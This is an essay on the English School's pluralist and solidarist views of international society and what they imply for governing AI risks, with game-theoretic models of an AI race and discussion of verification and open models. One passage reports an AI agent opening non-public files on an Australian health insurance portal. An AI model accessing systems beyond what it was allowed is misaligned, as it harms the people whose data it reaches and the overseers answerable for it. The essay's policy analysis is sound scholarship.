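# Pluralist and solidarist international society and the management of AI risk

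## What pluralists and solidarists disagree about

Scholars in the English School of international relations study how states keep order among themselves without a government above them. They argue that states form an international society, in which states recognise common rules and maintain common institutions, such as diplomacy and treaties, because each expects to benefit. These scholars disagree about how much such a society can do. Pluralists think states differ too deeply over religion, politics and the good life to agree on more than minimum rules for living side by side. Solidarists think states can also adopt common purposes and act together against a state that defies them.

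This dispute is decades older than any worry about artificial intelligence, but it affects which proposals for managing the dangers of advanced AI seem feasible. Some proposals involve little more than a line of communication between rival governments. Others would limit what anyone may build, with inspectors in every country that has the necessary chips and penalties for governments that refuse. A pluralist order could support the modest proposals, but the ambitious ones require a degree of cooperation that pluralists doubt states can achieve.

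The school grew out of the British Committee on the Theory of International Politics, a discussion group that included Martin Wight and his intellectual heir Hedley Bull from 1959. Kingsbury's *A Grotian Tradition of Theory and Practice?* recounts how Wight divided thought about world politics into a tradition of power politics after Machiavelli and Hobbes, a progressive tradition after Kant, and a middle way that he named after the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius (1583–1645). Pluralists and solidarists both belong to the middle way, and they agree that rules among states are real and that there will be no world government.

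Bull gave the idea of international society its standard form in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). Members of such a society generally accept limits on violence, keep their promises and respect one another's possessions. By "institutions" Bull meant settled habits and practices more than organisations, and he listed five: the balance of power, international law, diplomacy, war, and the special responsibilities of the great powers. He included war because states have long fought under rules and have sometimes fought to uphold them. Pluralists and solidarists first disagreed about the use of war to uphold rules.

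### Sovereignty, non-intervention and the veto

A state is sovereign when its government has final authority over a territory and its people and answers to no outside superior. For every state to be sovereign, governments must follow the rule of non-intervention, which forbids them to force their will on one another's internal affairs. Williams, in *Pluralism, solidarism and the emergence of world society in English School theory*, takes his account of the rule's origins from David Blaney and Naeem Inayatullah. The European rulers who made the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 had not settled which version of Christianity was true. They left each ruler to deal with the question at home and agreed not to interfere in one another's answers. Blaney and Inayatullah call this "the Westphalian deferral", because the rulers put off the problem of living with deep disagreement and nobody has solved it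 since.

The United Nations Charter of 1945 rests on sovereign equality and non-intervention, but it also provides for joint enforcement, in which states act together, by sanctions or force, against a state that breaks a shared rule. If the Security Council, a body of fifteen states, finds that a situation threatens the peace, it may order sanctions that every UN member must apply, or authorise force. Article 2(7) keeps the UN out of matters that are essentially domestic, with an exception for these enforcement measures. Council decisions on anything but procedure need nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto them by voting against.

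The UN Charter is an odd hybrid of solidarist and pluralist theory. It establishes a solidarist procedure but gives five states a veto over its use against themselves or anyone they choose to protect. Whether that was hypocrisy or good sense depends on one's view of the argument Bull made two decades later.

### Grotius and the later lawyers

Bull's essay "The Grotian Conception of International Society" appeared in 1966 in *Diplomatic Investigations*, a volume of the British Committee's papers that Wight edited with the historian Herbert Butterfield. Bull defined solidarity narrowly, as states standing together to enforce the law. Solidarists assume that states do so, or could come to. Pluralists think that states can agree on certain minimum purposes, but not on enforcing the law.

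Solidarity in Bull's sense requires only that states reliably combine against a lawbreaker. States that detest one another can therefore have it, while states that trade heavily, share a religion and like one another lack it if each would ignore a treaty violation by one of them.

Bull took the solidarist position from Grotius, who published *On the Law of War and Peace* in 1625, during the Thirty Years War. He took the pluralist position from later lawyers, above all the Swiss diplomat Emer de Vattel, who published *The Law of Nations* in 1758, and Lassa Oppenheim, who wrote the 1905 textbook that a generation of British international lawyers studied. He compared the two positions on the place of war, the sources of law and the standing of individuals.

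Grotius thought that a state could lawfully fight only for a proper cause, such as defence, the recovery of property or the punishment of a wrong. On this view, a just war resembled a lawsuit for a state that had no court to go to. Later lawyers gave up judging causes. Vattel left the justice of a war to the ruler's conscience and held that, if a sovereign opened a war in due form, states must treat its effects as lawful for both sides. Oppenheim treated going to war as a political decision that the law could not forbid, though it could regulate how the war was fought. John Williams's study of Bull and the just war tradition, *Mislaid foundations and lost opportunities*, quotes the essay's summary of this position, that telling just causes from unjust ones is a task for ethics and "no part of international law".

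Grotius relied heavily on natural law as a source of law, meaning the rules that any reasoning person can supposedly work out without a legislature. Oppenheim recognised custom and treaty, which rest on states' consent. The difference affects whether a rule can be enforced against a state that has not agreed to it. If the rule rests on reason, a state cannot escape it by declining to sign, and others may hold that state to it. But if the rule rests on consent, a state outside the treaty owes the treaty's members nothing, and members who punish it are only using their greater power to impose their will.

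Grotius placed states within a wider community of all humankind, in which individuals have rights and duties of their own. He allowed a ruler to wage war on behalf of another ruler's oppressed subjects, although he was very reluctant to let those subjects rebel. Oppenheim held that international law applies only between states, which make rules about people much as they make rules about ships or rivers. If individuals have legal standing, what a government does at home becomes other governments' legal business, which weakens the protection from outside interference associated with the 1648 Peace of Westphalia.

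Historians have criticized this use of Grotius. Kingsbury reports the objection of J. G. A. Pocock and Quentin Skinner, who want scholars to read old texts in the context of the debates in which they were written and who distrust claims about four-century traditions. Peter Haggenmacher goes further, arguing that Grotius's 1625 book is only about just war and contains no system of international law in the modern sense. Renée Jeffery, whom Williams follows on this point, thinks that Bull read Grotius partially and largely at second hand, and she rejects the line that later writers drew from Grotius to humanitarian intervention. Kingsbury partly defends Bull, who distinguished what Grotius wrote from what a "Grotian tradition" came to mean and was more careful about this than Wight.

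Most of these objections do not undermine the argument, since "Grotian" can label a position even if Grotius would have rejected half of it. Williams takes a more serious objection from Edward Keene's 2002 work. The European powers that practised mutual non-intervention at home ran a separate order abroad, where colonies and half-sovereign rulers had no claim to be left alone, and Grotius supplied some of the legal reasoning for it. For centuries, coexistence applied only among members, who decided who belonged. This history is a problem for anyone who describes pluralism as the order that leaves others in peace.

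### What follows if war is law enforcement

Bull found that Grotius's view of just war as law enforcement calls into question most of the rules that states had developed for their wars. On this view, the two sides are like a police officer and a robber. The officer may use force, but the robber may not use it back. A shopkeeper who sells the robber ammunition does wrong, and so does a friend who helps him because he promised he always would.

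Treating war as police action first removes the equality between the two sides. Under the rules that Oppenheim described, soldiers in both armies hold the same rights. Each may attack the other and each must spare prisoners, regardless of who started the war. If one army is the police, the other's soldiers are accomplices in a crime, and it is hard to see why they should have any rights in the fight. Grotius saw this implication and avoided it. He allowed that the customary law of nations gave both sides the same impunity, whatever natural law implied, and then spent several chapters urging the just side to be moderate. Modern states have also kept the two sides equal. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, three decades after the UN Charter outlawed aggression, affirms that its protections apply whatever the causes for which the parties fight.

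The solidarist view of war as law enforcement also makes neutrality suspect, since nobody may be impartial between a police officer and a robber. Under the older law, a neutral state had to treat both belligerents impartially, and both had to leave it in peace. This kept wars small because a state could stay out without offending either side. Grotius instead told neutrals to do nothing that would strengthen a wicked cause or hamper a just one, and to treat the sides alike only where the merits were in doubt. Article 2(5) of the UN Charter is close to his position. It requires members to help the UN in any action it takes and to give no help to a state against which it is acting.

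Solidarism also weakens alliances. An alliance is useful because its members promise to help each other without first judging who is in the right. States join one to balance a power they fear, and the balance holds only if that power expects the members to keep their promise. Grotius held that no one owes an ally help in an unjust war. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's obligations under the Charter override its obligations under other treaties, so on paper an alliance must yield to a finding by the Security Council. A government that takes this seriously can no longer be sure that its allies will help, and neither can the rival the alliance is meant to deter.

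The same reasoning applies to measures milder than war. If an embargo or the seizure of a cargo is law enforcement, its target has no right to retaliate, and other countries have no right to go on trading as before.

### Bull's objection to premature enforcement

None of these consequences would be regrettable if everyone knew which side had broken the law. Bull's objection starts from the fact that states usually disagree about this.

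Inside a country, enforcement works because somebody has the authority to say what the law is and who has broken it. Williams infers from Bull's text that the comparison with domestic law holds only if states have authoritative law-making bodies or a wide consensus on what the law is and who may enforce it, and preferably both. States have such bodies only where they have agreed to them. Enforcement therefore depends on consensus, which is generally missing when a serious war breaks out.

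Under the doctrine that a just war is law enforcement, any government that believes itself in the right is entitled to act as the police, but the doctrine does nothing to produce agreement about which side is just. Both governments may sincerely believe they are in the right, and each then has grounds to treat the enemy's soldiers as criminals, put pressure on neutrals and denounce the other side's allies as accessories. A compromise peace begins to look like a bargain with a felon. The law goes unenforced because no group of states is united and strong enough to enforce it, and the older rules that used to limit the fighting lose their authority too. States that attempt the stronger order too early may therefore lose the old limits on war without establishing that order. Vattel made part of this argument in 1758, when he warned that if only the just side had the rights of war, both sides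 would claim them and the fighting would grow more cruel.

India's seizure of Goa in December 1961 is a fair, small-scale test of this disagreement. Portugal had held the territory since the sixteenth century, and the Western powers on the Security Council treated the invasion as a clear breach of the UN Charter. India's delegate replied that a country cannot commit aggression against its own frontier and its own people. The Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution calling for a ceasefire and an Indian withdrawal. In 1977 Bull listed Goa, Indonesia's seizure of West Irian in 1962 and India's part in the creation of Bangladesh in 1971 as cases in which he thought international society had acquiesced. Williams notes that Bull doubted the claims to justice behind such wars but granted that such appeals remained powerful.

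Goa supports the premise of the objection, since two groups of governments read the same Charter and reached opposite judgments. It does not support the conclusion, because no wider war followed and the laws of war did not weaken. However, the other powers had dropped the matter, as a pluralist would have advised.

Solidarists reply that Bull called the enforcement of law premature, which implies that it might one day be appropriate, but offered no way of telling when. Consensus may grow because states enforce a rule together and get used to doing so, in which case waiting for consensus would prevent it from forming. R. J. Vincent, Nicholas Wheeler and Andrew Linklater, the solidarists whom Williams sets against Bull, claim only that states agree on a few matters of justice, with genocide as the standard example. Solidarists can also object that rules which treat both sides of a conflict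 alike benefit the attacker, a moral problem that Bull's essay does not dwell on.

Bull was less consistent than the objection suggests. In *The Anarchical Society* he allowed that a war can serve order among states by upholding the law, by stopping one state from growing strong enough to dominate the rest and, "more doubtfully", by putting right an unjust state of affairs. Williams argues that a writer who grants that some wars uphold the law has already made a judgement about causes, and cannot then leave causes to private ethics. That seems right as criticism of Bull's system. It weakens the objection less, because the objection concerns what happens when governments act on such judgements without agreeing on them.

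The strength of the objection depends on which premise it rests on. Bull believed, at least early on, that there is no moral truth that could settle moral disagreements. In *The Control of the Arms Race* he wrote that people create their moral criteria and do not discover them, so that a country debating the morality of war is only "talking to ourselves, about ourselves". A reader who thinks some moral claims are true will reject this, but the objection requires only that powerful governments will, for whatever reason, dispute who broke the rule. Such disputes become less likely as a rule becomes more precise and a breach easier to see. A ban on possessing a certain object above a certain size leaves much less room for argument than "Do not commit aggression", provided someone can go and look. Verification, which means checking whether parties keep an agreement, can therefore catch violations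 and also supply some of the agreement about facts whose absence worried Bull, though it cannot make a government act on what the inspectors find.

### How far Bull moved

In the last years before his death in 1985, Bull wrote more warmly about justice. Readers often take *Justice in International Relations*, two lectures from 1983, as his most solidarist work. In the lectures he spoke of a growing cosmopolitan moral awareness, a concern for human beings whichever state they live in. He also thought Western democracies had a duty to extend the rights of individuals.

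In "Hedley Bull's Pluralism of the Intellect and Solidarism of the Will" (1996), Wheeler and Tim Dunne argue that Bull came to want a more solidarist world and to think that states earn their standing by what they do for people. In their view, however, he did not find in states' behaviour the consensus that such a world would need.

The passages Williams quotes from the lectures support such a cautious reading. Bull still refused to say that states or people have natural rights. He grounded the duty to promote human rights in liberalism itself: "Our own moral premise requires it." He also warned his audience not to act as though their ideas were bound to win general agreement. So his conclusion had changed more than its foundations. A liberal state has its own reasons to care about people abroad, but those reasons do not entitle it to enforce its views on governments that never shared them.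 Bull's late work is therefore weak evidence that he had dropped his objection of 1966.

After the Cold War, the argument turned to humanitarian intervention. Wheeler defended it as a legitimate exception to non-intervention, while Robert Jackson opposed it as a danger to order among states. The debate led most people to associate solidarism with human rights and Western military intervention, and Barry Buzan then spent a decade trying to break that association.

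### Buzan's revisions

Buzan wanted to clear up a confusion about who is supposed to be in solidarity with whom. Cosmopolitan solidarism holds that individual human beings form a moral community to which states answer. State-centric solidarism is about governments, which may converge on common values and projects without thinking much about individuals. *The English School in retrospect and prospect* (Wilson, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a symposium on Buzan's 2014 textbook, reports his view that pluralists had portrayed solidarism as cosmopolitan and exaggerated its threat to sovereignty. He found that this portrayal had little to do with what mainstream solidarists wrote, and that most of the progress they could point to had come through the society of states and with its consent.

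On Buzan's account, states move into solidarism when they go beyond coexistence to cooperation and convergence, so the difference between pluralism and solidarism is one of degree. At one end, states leave each other alone. A little further along they run joint projects, and at the far end, as in the European Union, they become more alike and share much of their government. Buzan's examples of solidarist practice include the market, democracy, human rights and environmental stewardship. But solidarism does not have to be liberal. Andrew Hurrell describes the Holy Alliance of 1815, in which the monarchs of Russia, Austria and Prussia joined forces, as a reactionary form of state solidarism, and Wilson and colleagues repeat the example.

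The Holy Alliance is an early case of great powers backing enforcement inside other states. Austrian troops put down a constitutional revolution in Naples in 1821 with the approval of Russia and Prussia, and a French army did the same in Spain two years later. Britain had helped the three eastern monarchies defeat Napoleon, but it refused to accept any general right to police other governments. The eastern monarchs shared a purpose and agreed on who the enemy was. They also used force only against weaker countries, never against one another.

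Hurrell also distinguishes consensual from coercive solidarism, and treats the move from consent to coercion as a newer feature of liberal solidarism. Bull, however, defined solidarity in terms of enforcing the law. If states can share a demanding purpose and pursue it by consent, his definition would miss a good deal of solidarism.

In *From International to World Society?* (2004), Buzan adapts a scheme from the American theorist Alexander Wendt to explain why states keep rules. A state may comply because others would force it to, because it calculates that compliance is in its interest, or because it believes the rule is right. Coercion, calculation and belief can each sustain any rule, however modest or ambitious. Two enemies may respect a border purely out of fear, and a group of governments may stick to an intrusive common project only because each benefits from it.

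The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows how the motives mix. Its purpose went well beyond coexistence, since every party had to change what its own factories made. Some governments had come to believe the science. Others joined because a common fund would pay the costs of poorer countries, or because members restricted trade in the banned substances with countries that stayed outside. No state used military force to enforce it. The case is hard to classify under Bull's definition but fits easily under Buzan's.

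Wilson and colleagues call his definition "arguably too encompassing". If any cooperation beyond mutual toleration counts, few treaties fall outside it, and a pluralist could readily accept most of them. Bull's narrower test has the advantage of focusing on the hard part, joint enforcement. It makes sense to treat common purpose and joint enforcement as separate properties. States can share a purpose without joint enforcement, as in a research programme that any member may leave. They can also jointly enforce a rule of coexistence, as when they combine to drive an invader back over a border. Much confused argument about what governments "would never accept" comes from conflating the two.

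### Pluralism as an ethical position

So far pluralism has appeared mainly as caution about consequences. This version holds that states agree on little, so pushing them beyond what they agree on risks the order they have. Jackson's *The Global Covenant* (2000), the fullest recent statement of this view, puts order above justice where the two conflict. Someone could accept this view and still regret that humanity is not more united.

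Williams thinks that this concedes too much. In his view, pluralists have argued only from danger and so let solidarists claim the progressive cause, which makes the debate look like one between idealists and people who are merely afraid. He starts from what he calls ethical diversity, a lack of agreement on the good life and the status of human beings, or even on whether such agreement is possible. Solidarists treat this as a disagreement that dialogue and institutions may resolve. Williams thinks that how a society handles such differences is itself an ethical matter, and that an order that leaves room for them may be valuable in itself.

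He argues that Bull and Jackson, the pluralists he builds on, treat territory as fixed and a state's collapse as a domestic matter, and that they assume human diversity fits neatly within national borders. He notes that the index of Jackson's book has no entry for globalisation or economics. If the Westphalian deferral is breaking down, because the things people disagree about no longer stay inside borders, a pluralist cannot simply defend the borders.

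Williams extends pluralism beyond the state. He offers an initial defence of a pluralist world society, in which individuals count for more than governments and states are no longer the leading actors. English School writers had assumed that such a society would be solidarist more or less by definition, but Williams denies the link. Wilson and colleagues report a stronger version of his claim, that world society is inherently pluralist because ethical diversity runs so deep, while solidarism at least has a chance in the society of states. This version also fits Buzan's observation that solidarist progress has come mostly through governments.

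Protecting diversity among states can conflict with protecting diversity among people. A government that invokes its country's distinct way of life may be suppressing several others within its borders. Non-intervention protects that government, but it protects minorities only if the government does. Williams moves beyond the state partly to address this problem, but he also moves away from non-intervention, the rule that made pluralism practical, because someone would have to carry out a duty to protect diversity everywhere.

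Even so, Williams's position gives advocates of enforcement more to prove. To answer Bull, it would be enough to show that the great powers really agree and that enforcement would hold, but to answer Williams they must also show that the people subject to enforcement share its purpose, and that it is more than the preference of whoever is strong enough to impose it. This is easiest to show for a purpose like survival, which nearly every way of life presupposes, and becomes harder as "safety" comes to include judgements about what a society should be allowed to become.

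### Four questions for reading a case

The theory's distinctions yield four questions to ask about any arrangement among states, past or proposed, which makes the theory useful for more than labelling existing treaties pluralist or solidarist.

1. Is the purpose coexistence, or something more? A hotline or a promise not to interfere keeps states out of each other's way, and each can go on living as it did. A common purpose asks them to change something at home. Preambles are a bad guide here, because governments like to describe modest bargains in the language of humanity. The better evidence is what a party must stop doing, or let others see, on its own territory.

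2. Do the rules bind the great powers themselves? Strong states have often joined to hold weaker ones to a standard, as the monarchs of 1815 did. That takes agreement among the strong but no submission by them. An arrangement under which a great power accepts limits on itself, and would face consequences for breaking them, is much rarer and tells far more about whether solidarity exists among rivals. A veto settles part of the answer in advance.

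3. Who enforces? It may be a body with authority over all the parties, a coalition that acts in the body's name, a single powerful state, or nobody. Often it is each party for itself, through the threat to withdraw if the other cheats. Two rivals who admit each other's inspectors on such terms have accepted a good deal of intrusion, and still neither has agreed to let anyone punish it. Bull's objection applies with most force where several parties can each claim the right to enforce.

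4. Why do states comply? Coercion, calculation and belief can produce the same conduct for years, and an observer may be unable to tell them apart until conditions change. Compliance from calculation lasts while the sums come out the same way, and a new weapon or a sudden lead over a rival can alter them overnight. Compliance from fear lasts as long as the stronger party's attention. Belief is the sturdiest of the three and the hardest to establish, since governments profess it in every case.

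## Which AI risks would need joint enforcement

The dangers grouped together as AI risk have little in common except the technology, and they require very different responses from governments. They include a warning system that mistakes an exercise for an attack, a terrorist who gets AI help with a pathogen, a program that accidentally accesses a foreign database, and a superintelligence that nobody can switch off. A treaty that deals well with one may be useless against another.

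The economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) offers a way to sort AI risks. Barrett asks why countries supply some goods that benefit everyone but fail to supply others. Some of these goods need only one capable country. Anomaly's (2009) review of the book, also titled *Why Cooperate?*, gives the example of a missile system for deflecting an asteroid, which a threatened country would build for its own sake. Other goods, such as a stable climate, depend on the combined effort of many countries, though a country as small as Monaco can stay out without doing much harm.

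Two more of Barrett's categories, weakest-link goods and mutual restraint, matter most for AI. A weakest-link good depends on whichever states contribute least, so one failure can spoil it for everyone. Mutual restraint means agreeing on what states ought not to do. A state that fails to contribute to a weakest-link good often lacks the means, and other countries can help it. A state that abandons mutual restraint usually had the means to keep it but saw an advantage in not doing so, which help does not remedy.

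### Accidents and misread signals

Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, plan supplies, steer drones and suggest targets. Maas (2023) warns that each such use adds places where equipment or operators can fail, and that military AI may change how secure rivals feel and make escalation more likely. Buzan (2026), in *We Will Need to Be Lucky*, thinks a war between great powers would now come mainly from a mistake or miscalculation, since nuclear weapons still deter and none of these powers wants to run the world. In Kot's interview *Barry Buzan*, he points to "infrastructure war", in which states attack each other's networks without knowing how far they can go before the other side shoots back. He does not mention AI there, but software that finds and carries out such attacks by itself would make that limit harder to judge.

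A rule of coexistence would cover most of this. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, a rule of this kind, in 1972. Under it, captains stopped simulating attacks on each other's ships and signalled their manoeuvres, and the two navies met every year to review complaints. Neither could punish the other, and they mostly kept the rules because a collision was bad for both. A version for AI might include an emergency line, such as the AI-incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026, and a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, as Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024.

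Such a promise is hard to verify, because an inspector cannot tell by looking at a missile what software the chain of command uses. But a government that breaks it exposes itself, as well as its rival, to the risk of an accident. The bigger obstacle, which joint enforcement would not remove, is that governments sometimes want their rivals to be a little unsure of what their forces will do.

### Misuse by private groups, and the smallpox precedent

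A criminal gang could use a capable model to break into hospital networks, and a terrorist cell could use one to plan an attack with a pathogen. Almost every government wants to prevent such attacks within its own borders. Preventing them is also a weakest-link problem, because attackers can work from whichever country has the laxest controls and their victims may live anywhere.

The eradication of smallpox shows that bitter rivals can pursue a purpose of this sort together. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958 and donated vaccine in enormous quantities. The United States put its weight behind the effort in the mid-1960s, and an American, D. A. Henderson, ran the World Health Organization's intensified programme from 1967. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977. The goal was far more demanding than coexistence, because vaccinators had to reach villages in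 dozens of countries, yet neither superpower had to threaten the other to achieve it. (Vaccinators in India and Bangladesh did sometimes use force on individual people, which anyone who shares Williams's worries about diversity should keep in mind.)

Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, finds that in theory no country should have been tempted to free-ride by leaving the work to others, because a government that let the virus circulate would have kept the disease at home. Some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate it and needed help. Money was hard to raise, even though the benefits to the world exceeded the costs by more than 400 to 1. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* draws on Barrett's work to trace part of the difficulty to free-riding among donors, and quotes the official history's judgement that success was in doubt until almost the end.

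Raising money to eradicate smallpox was hard, so helping every government police AI misuse will not be easy. The comparison even understates the difficulty, because no government gained from having smallpox at home, whereas a government may gain from lax AI rules if they attract companies, or from sheltering hackers who rob only foreigners, as Russia has long done with ransomware gangs. Some pressure on unwilling governments is therefore necessary. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 and which includes both the United States and China, publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks elsewhere then treat business from those countries with suspicion. A similar list for AI would be a mild form of joint enforcement, and most of the countries on it would be weak states.

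### Agents that cross borders

In June 2026, an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. If a foreign official had opened the same files, Australians would have called it espionage. When an AI agent does it, the affected government must first establish whether anyone intended it, and a foreign company probably holds the records needed to find out.

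International law already has a rule for harm that crosses a border. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, that had damaged farms in the United States. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that had damaged British warships, because a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to injure foreign states. This is a very old type of coexistence rule, similar to the one that makes farmers liable for damage by their cattle. To comply with it, a government would have to supervise its own AI companies, report incidents promptly, hand over logs and perhaps pay compensation.

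Australia and the United States are allies and can settle an incident involving a stray AI agent by telephone. If a Chinese AI agent turned up in the files of an American weapons maker, officials in Washington would probably treat it as an attack until someone proved otherwise. Because rivals can misread a stray agent this way, their most urgent need is a quick explanation that the other side can believe. A state that gets no explanation may retaliate on its own. Bull's warning about governments that all claim to be the police applies here, though on a small scale as long as the harm is small.

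### The race to systems nobody can control

The most serious of the four risks is that developers build a system whose actions people can no longer stop or correct. The same system, or one slightly less capable, might give its owner great military and economic power. Each government therefore has a reason to continue development, but also a reason to want everyone to stop. Buzan groups AI with biotechnology and access to space as races that encourage competition, and contrasts them with climate change, which perhaps only worldwide cooperation can address.

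Mutual restraint in the AI race would require each government to hold back its own best companies and to believe that its rivals were doing the same. Governments would need to limit the training of frontier AI and verify compliance in the way a draft treaty to prevent superintelligence proposes. Whether they would also need to punish violations depends on how dangerous each side thinks the race is.

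Suppose two states each choose whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2.5. But if either races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe, in which case both get −20 instead. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Racing alone is then worth 5(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 5 − 25*p*. Holding back when the rival also holds back is worth 3. Holding back is therefore the best reply to a rival that holds back only if 5 − 25*p* is less than 3, which means *p* must exceed 0.08.

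If a rival is already racing, holding back is worth 1 − 21*p* to a state and racing is worth 2.5 − 22.5*p*. Racing is worth more for every *p* below 1, because a state that holds back is still exposed to the catastrophe its rival may cause.

| Probability of catastrophe | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 3.75 | 1.38 | −0.05 |
| 0.10 | 3 | 2.50 | 0.25 | −1.10 |
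| 0.20 | 3 | 0.00 | −2.00 | −3.20 |

When *p* is above 0.08, both states want to hold back, provided that each trusts the other to do so. Game theorists call this an assurance game. At *p* = 0.10 a state should hold back only if it is at least 73% sure that its rival will, while at *p* = 0.20 it needs to be only 29% sure. Inspectors can provide this confidence by confirming that the rival is holding back, so no punishment is needed.

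When *p* is below 0.08, the states face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Assurance does not help, because a state with proof that its rival is holding back still does better by racing. At *p* = 0.05 a state gains 0.75 by racing alone, so to deter it, the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty must exceed 0.75. The penalty must therefore exceed 1.5 if inspectors catch half of all cheats, and 7.5, which is more than the prize for winning the race, if they catch one in ten.

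A state can impose the penalty itself, without a court or a coalition, by racing again if it discovers the cheating early. The cheat's payoff then drops from 3.75 to about 1.38, which is enough to deter cheating if the chance of early detection is above about 32%. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to racing. Two rivals could therefore restrain each other through reciprocal inspection and the right to withdraw. This fails if the other side discovers the cheating only after the cheat's lead is too large to close.

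The 8% threshold depends entirely on the payoffs. If racing alone is worth 10 instead of 5, it rises to about 23%. If a catastrophe is a loss of 100 instead of 20, it falls to about 2%. Leaders who think mainly about extinction and leaders who think mainly about world leadership could therefore agree on the odds and still behave differently.

Barrett argued in later work on climate that states find it hard to enforce voluntary agreements but relatively easy to coordinate, according to course slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021). If he is right, treaty designers should try to turn prisoner's dilemmas into assurance games. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions did this, according to Anomaly, by taking effect once a quorum of countries had signed. In the example, a penalty of just over 0.75 does the same by making restraint the best reply to restraint. A state that expects its rival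 to race would still gain about 1.43 by racing, so even a treaty with penalties needs its members to expect restraint from each other.

### When governments disagree about the danger

So far both states have believed in the same *p*. In reality nobody knows it, and estimates differ widely.

Suppose that one government puts the probability at 0.15 and the other at 0.03. The more worried government values racing alone at 1.25, so it prefers both holding back, which it values at 3. The less worried government values racing alone at 4.25, so it races, and in effect this decides the matter for both. The more worried government can predict that choice and races too, although it values the result at about −0.88.

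The confident government also loses, since a race between the two is worth only about 1.83 to it, so both governments have reason to sign a treaty. The treaty would need an expected penalty of more than 1.25, and only one of the parties would ever be tempted enough for the penalty to affect its decision.

Better evidence might bring the two governments' estimates closer together. Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, proposes joint risk assessment by the two countries, along with coordination against malicious users and closer academic ties. In the example, a shared assessment that raised the confident government's estimate above 0.08 would remove the need for penalties. But evidence can also lower estimates. If safety research persuaded both governments that the risk had fallen from 10% to 5%, the race would be less deadly, but the agreement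 against it would be harder to keep. Governments may also misreport their beliefs, since one that planned to race in secret would have good reason to overstate its fear of the risk.

### More states, and the spread of open models

An agreement is easiest to maintain between two states. If each party has a 2% chance of breaking it in any year, and the chances are independent, the probability that both comply for a year is 96% (0.98 squared). For ten states, it is 82%. Over ten years, these probabilities fall to 67% and 13%. Independence is a crude assumption, because one defection would tempt others and a shared scare might keep every state compliant, but it is hard to think of a reason why a larger group would be safer.

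A larger group also needs a different penalty. If one of two rivals cheats, the other can punish it by racing again. Among ten states, racing again would also bring back the danger for eight others that had kept their word, and the cheating state might doubt that they would do it. The members need a penalty they can aim at one government, such as an embargo on chips, and they must impose it together, because a single supplier that kept selling would make it ineffective. This is joint enforcement in Bull's sense, and the need for it grows more with the number of capable states than with the distrust between any two of them.

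That number depends partly on open models, whose developers publish the trained weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a broader index of capability, it put the average lag at around three months. The two estimates used different methods, so they do not show that the gap shrank by nine months. Test scores may also overstate what open models can do, but the lag is still a matter of months.

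This matters most for misuse, because a gang only needs to run a model, and no government can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied. It matters less for the race, since pushing beyond the frontier also takes huge amounts of compute, which few countries have. But if the United States and China agreed to a freeze, other countries could catch up. At their present pace, some might do so within a year. They would probably slow down, though, because they learn a good deal from the leaders and because many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies that the freeze would cover. A deal between the two leaders could therefore provide more time, but it would have to bring in other states before they caught up.

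*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, also found that extra competitors add to the danger. In its model, each development team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0, which means certain disaster if it wins, to 1, which means no risk of disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The model also includes enmity, which is how much worse a team considers a rival's safe victory than its own. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as disaster.

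When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader keeps a level of safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, it keeps safety at 0.2, and the probability of disaster is 80%. At half that enmity, it keeps safety at 0.4. The average lead shrinks as the number of teams grows. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two teams is a third when there are two teams and an eleventh when there are ten.

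Unlike the states in the two-state example, the teams in the model cannot agree to stay out of the race and can only choose how carelessly to run it. Both set-ups favour fewer competitors and less hostility, but they seem to differ on information. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take greater risks when they know more about capabilities, including their own. This counts less against inspectors than it may seem to, because the teams in the model learn who is ahead and cannot commit themselves to caution, whereas inspectors who check a limit on training would tell each side whether the other is keeping its promise. The finding is still a good reason to design inspections that reveal as little as possible about how close each side is to the next breakthrough.

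### What English School writers have said about AI

English School writers have said little about which AI risks would need joint enforcement. Buzan's article is mainly about climate change and treats AI as both a threat and an opportunity. He describes an emerging world of "deep pluralism", in which more countries and cultures hold wealth, power and authority than at any time in the past two centuries, and each great power looks after itself. He worries that such a world will be badly under-managed. If it becomes more cooperative, he expects some form of concert, in which the major powers take up shared problems one by one. His list of those problems includes scientific and technical advances that change what it means to be human.

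There is some precedent for a great-power concert on AI. In *Great power management in international society* (2016), Buzan and Shunji Cui trace how the managing role of the great powers has changed since the eighteenth century, including its extension from traditional security to non-traditional concerns. Such a concert could have a common purpose without joint enforcement among its members.

Buzan's account of how such a concert might form fits AI less well than climate change. He imagines global warming doing more damage every year until leaders see that self-reliance is futile, and he thinks it would be lucky if no sudden tipping point came first. A loss of control over AI might not develop so gradually. Leaders could learn something from small incidents like the one in Australia, but people can attribute each one to a fault that engineers will fix.

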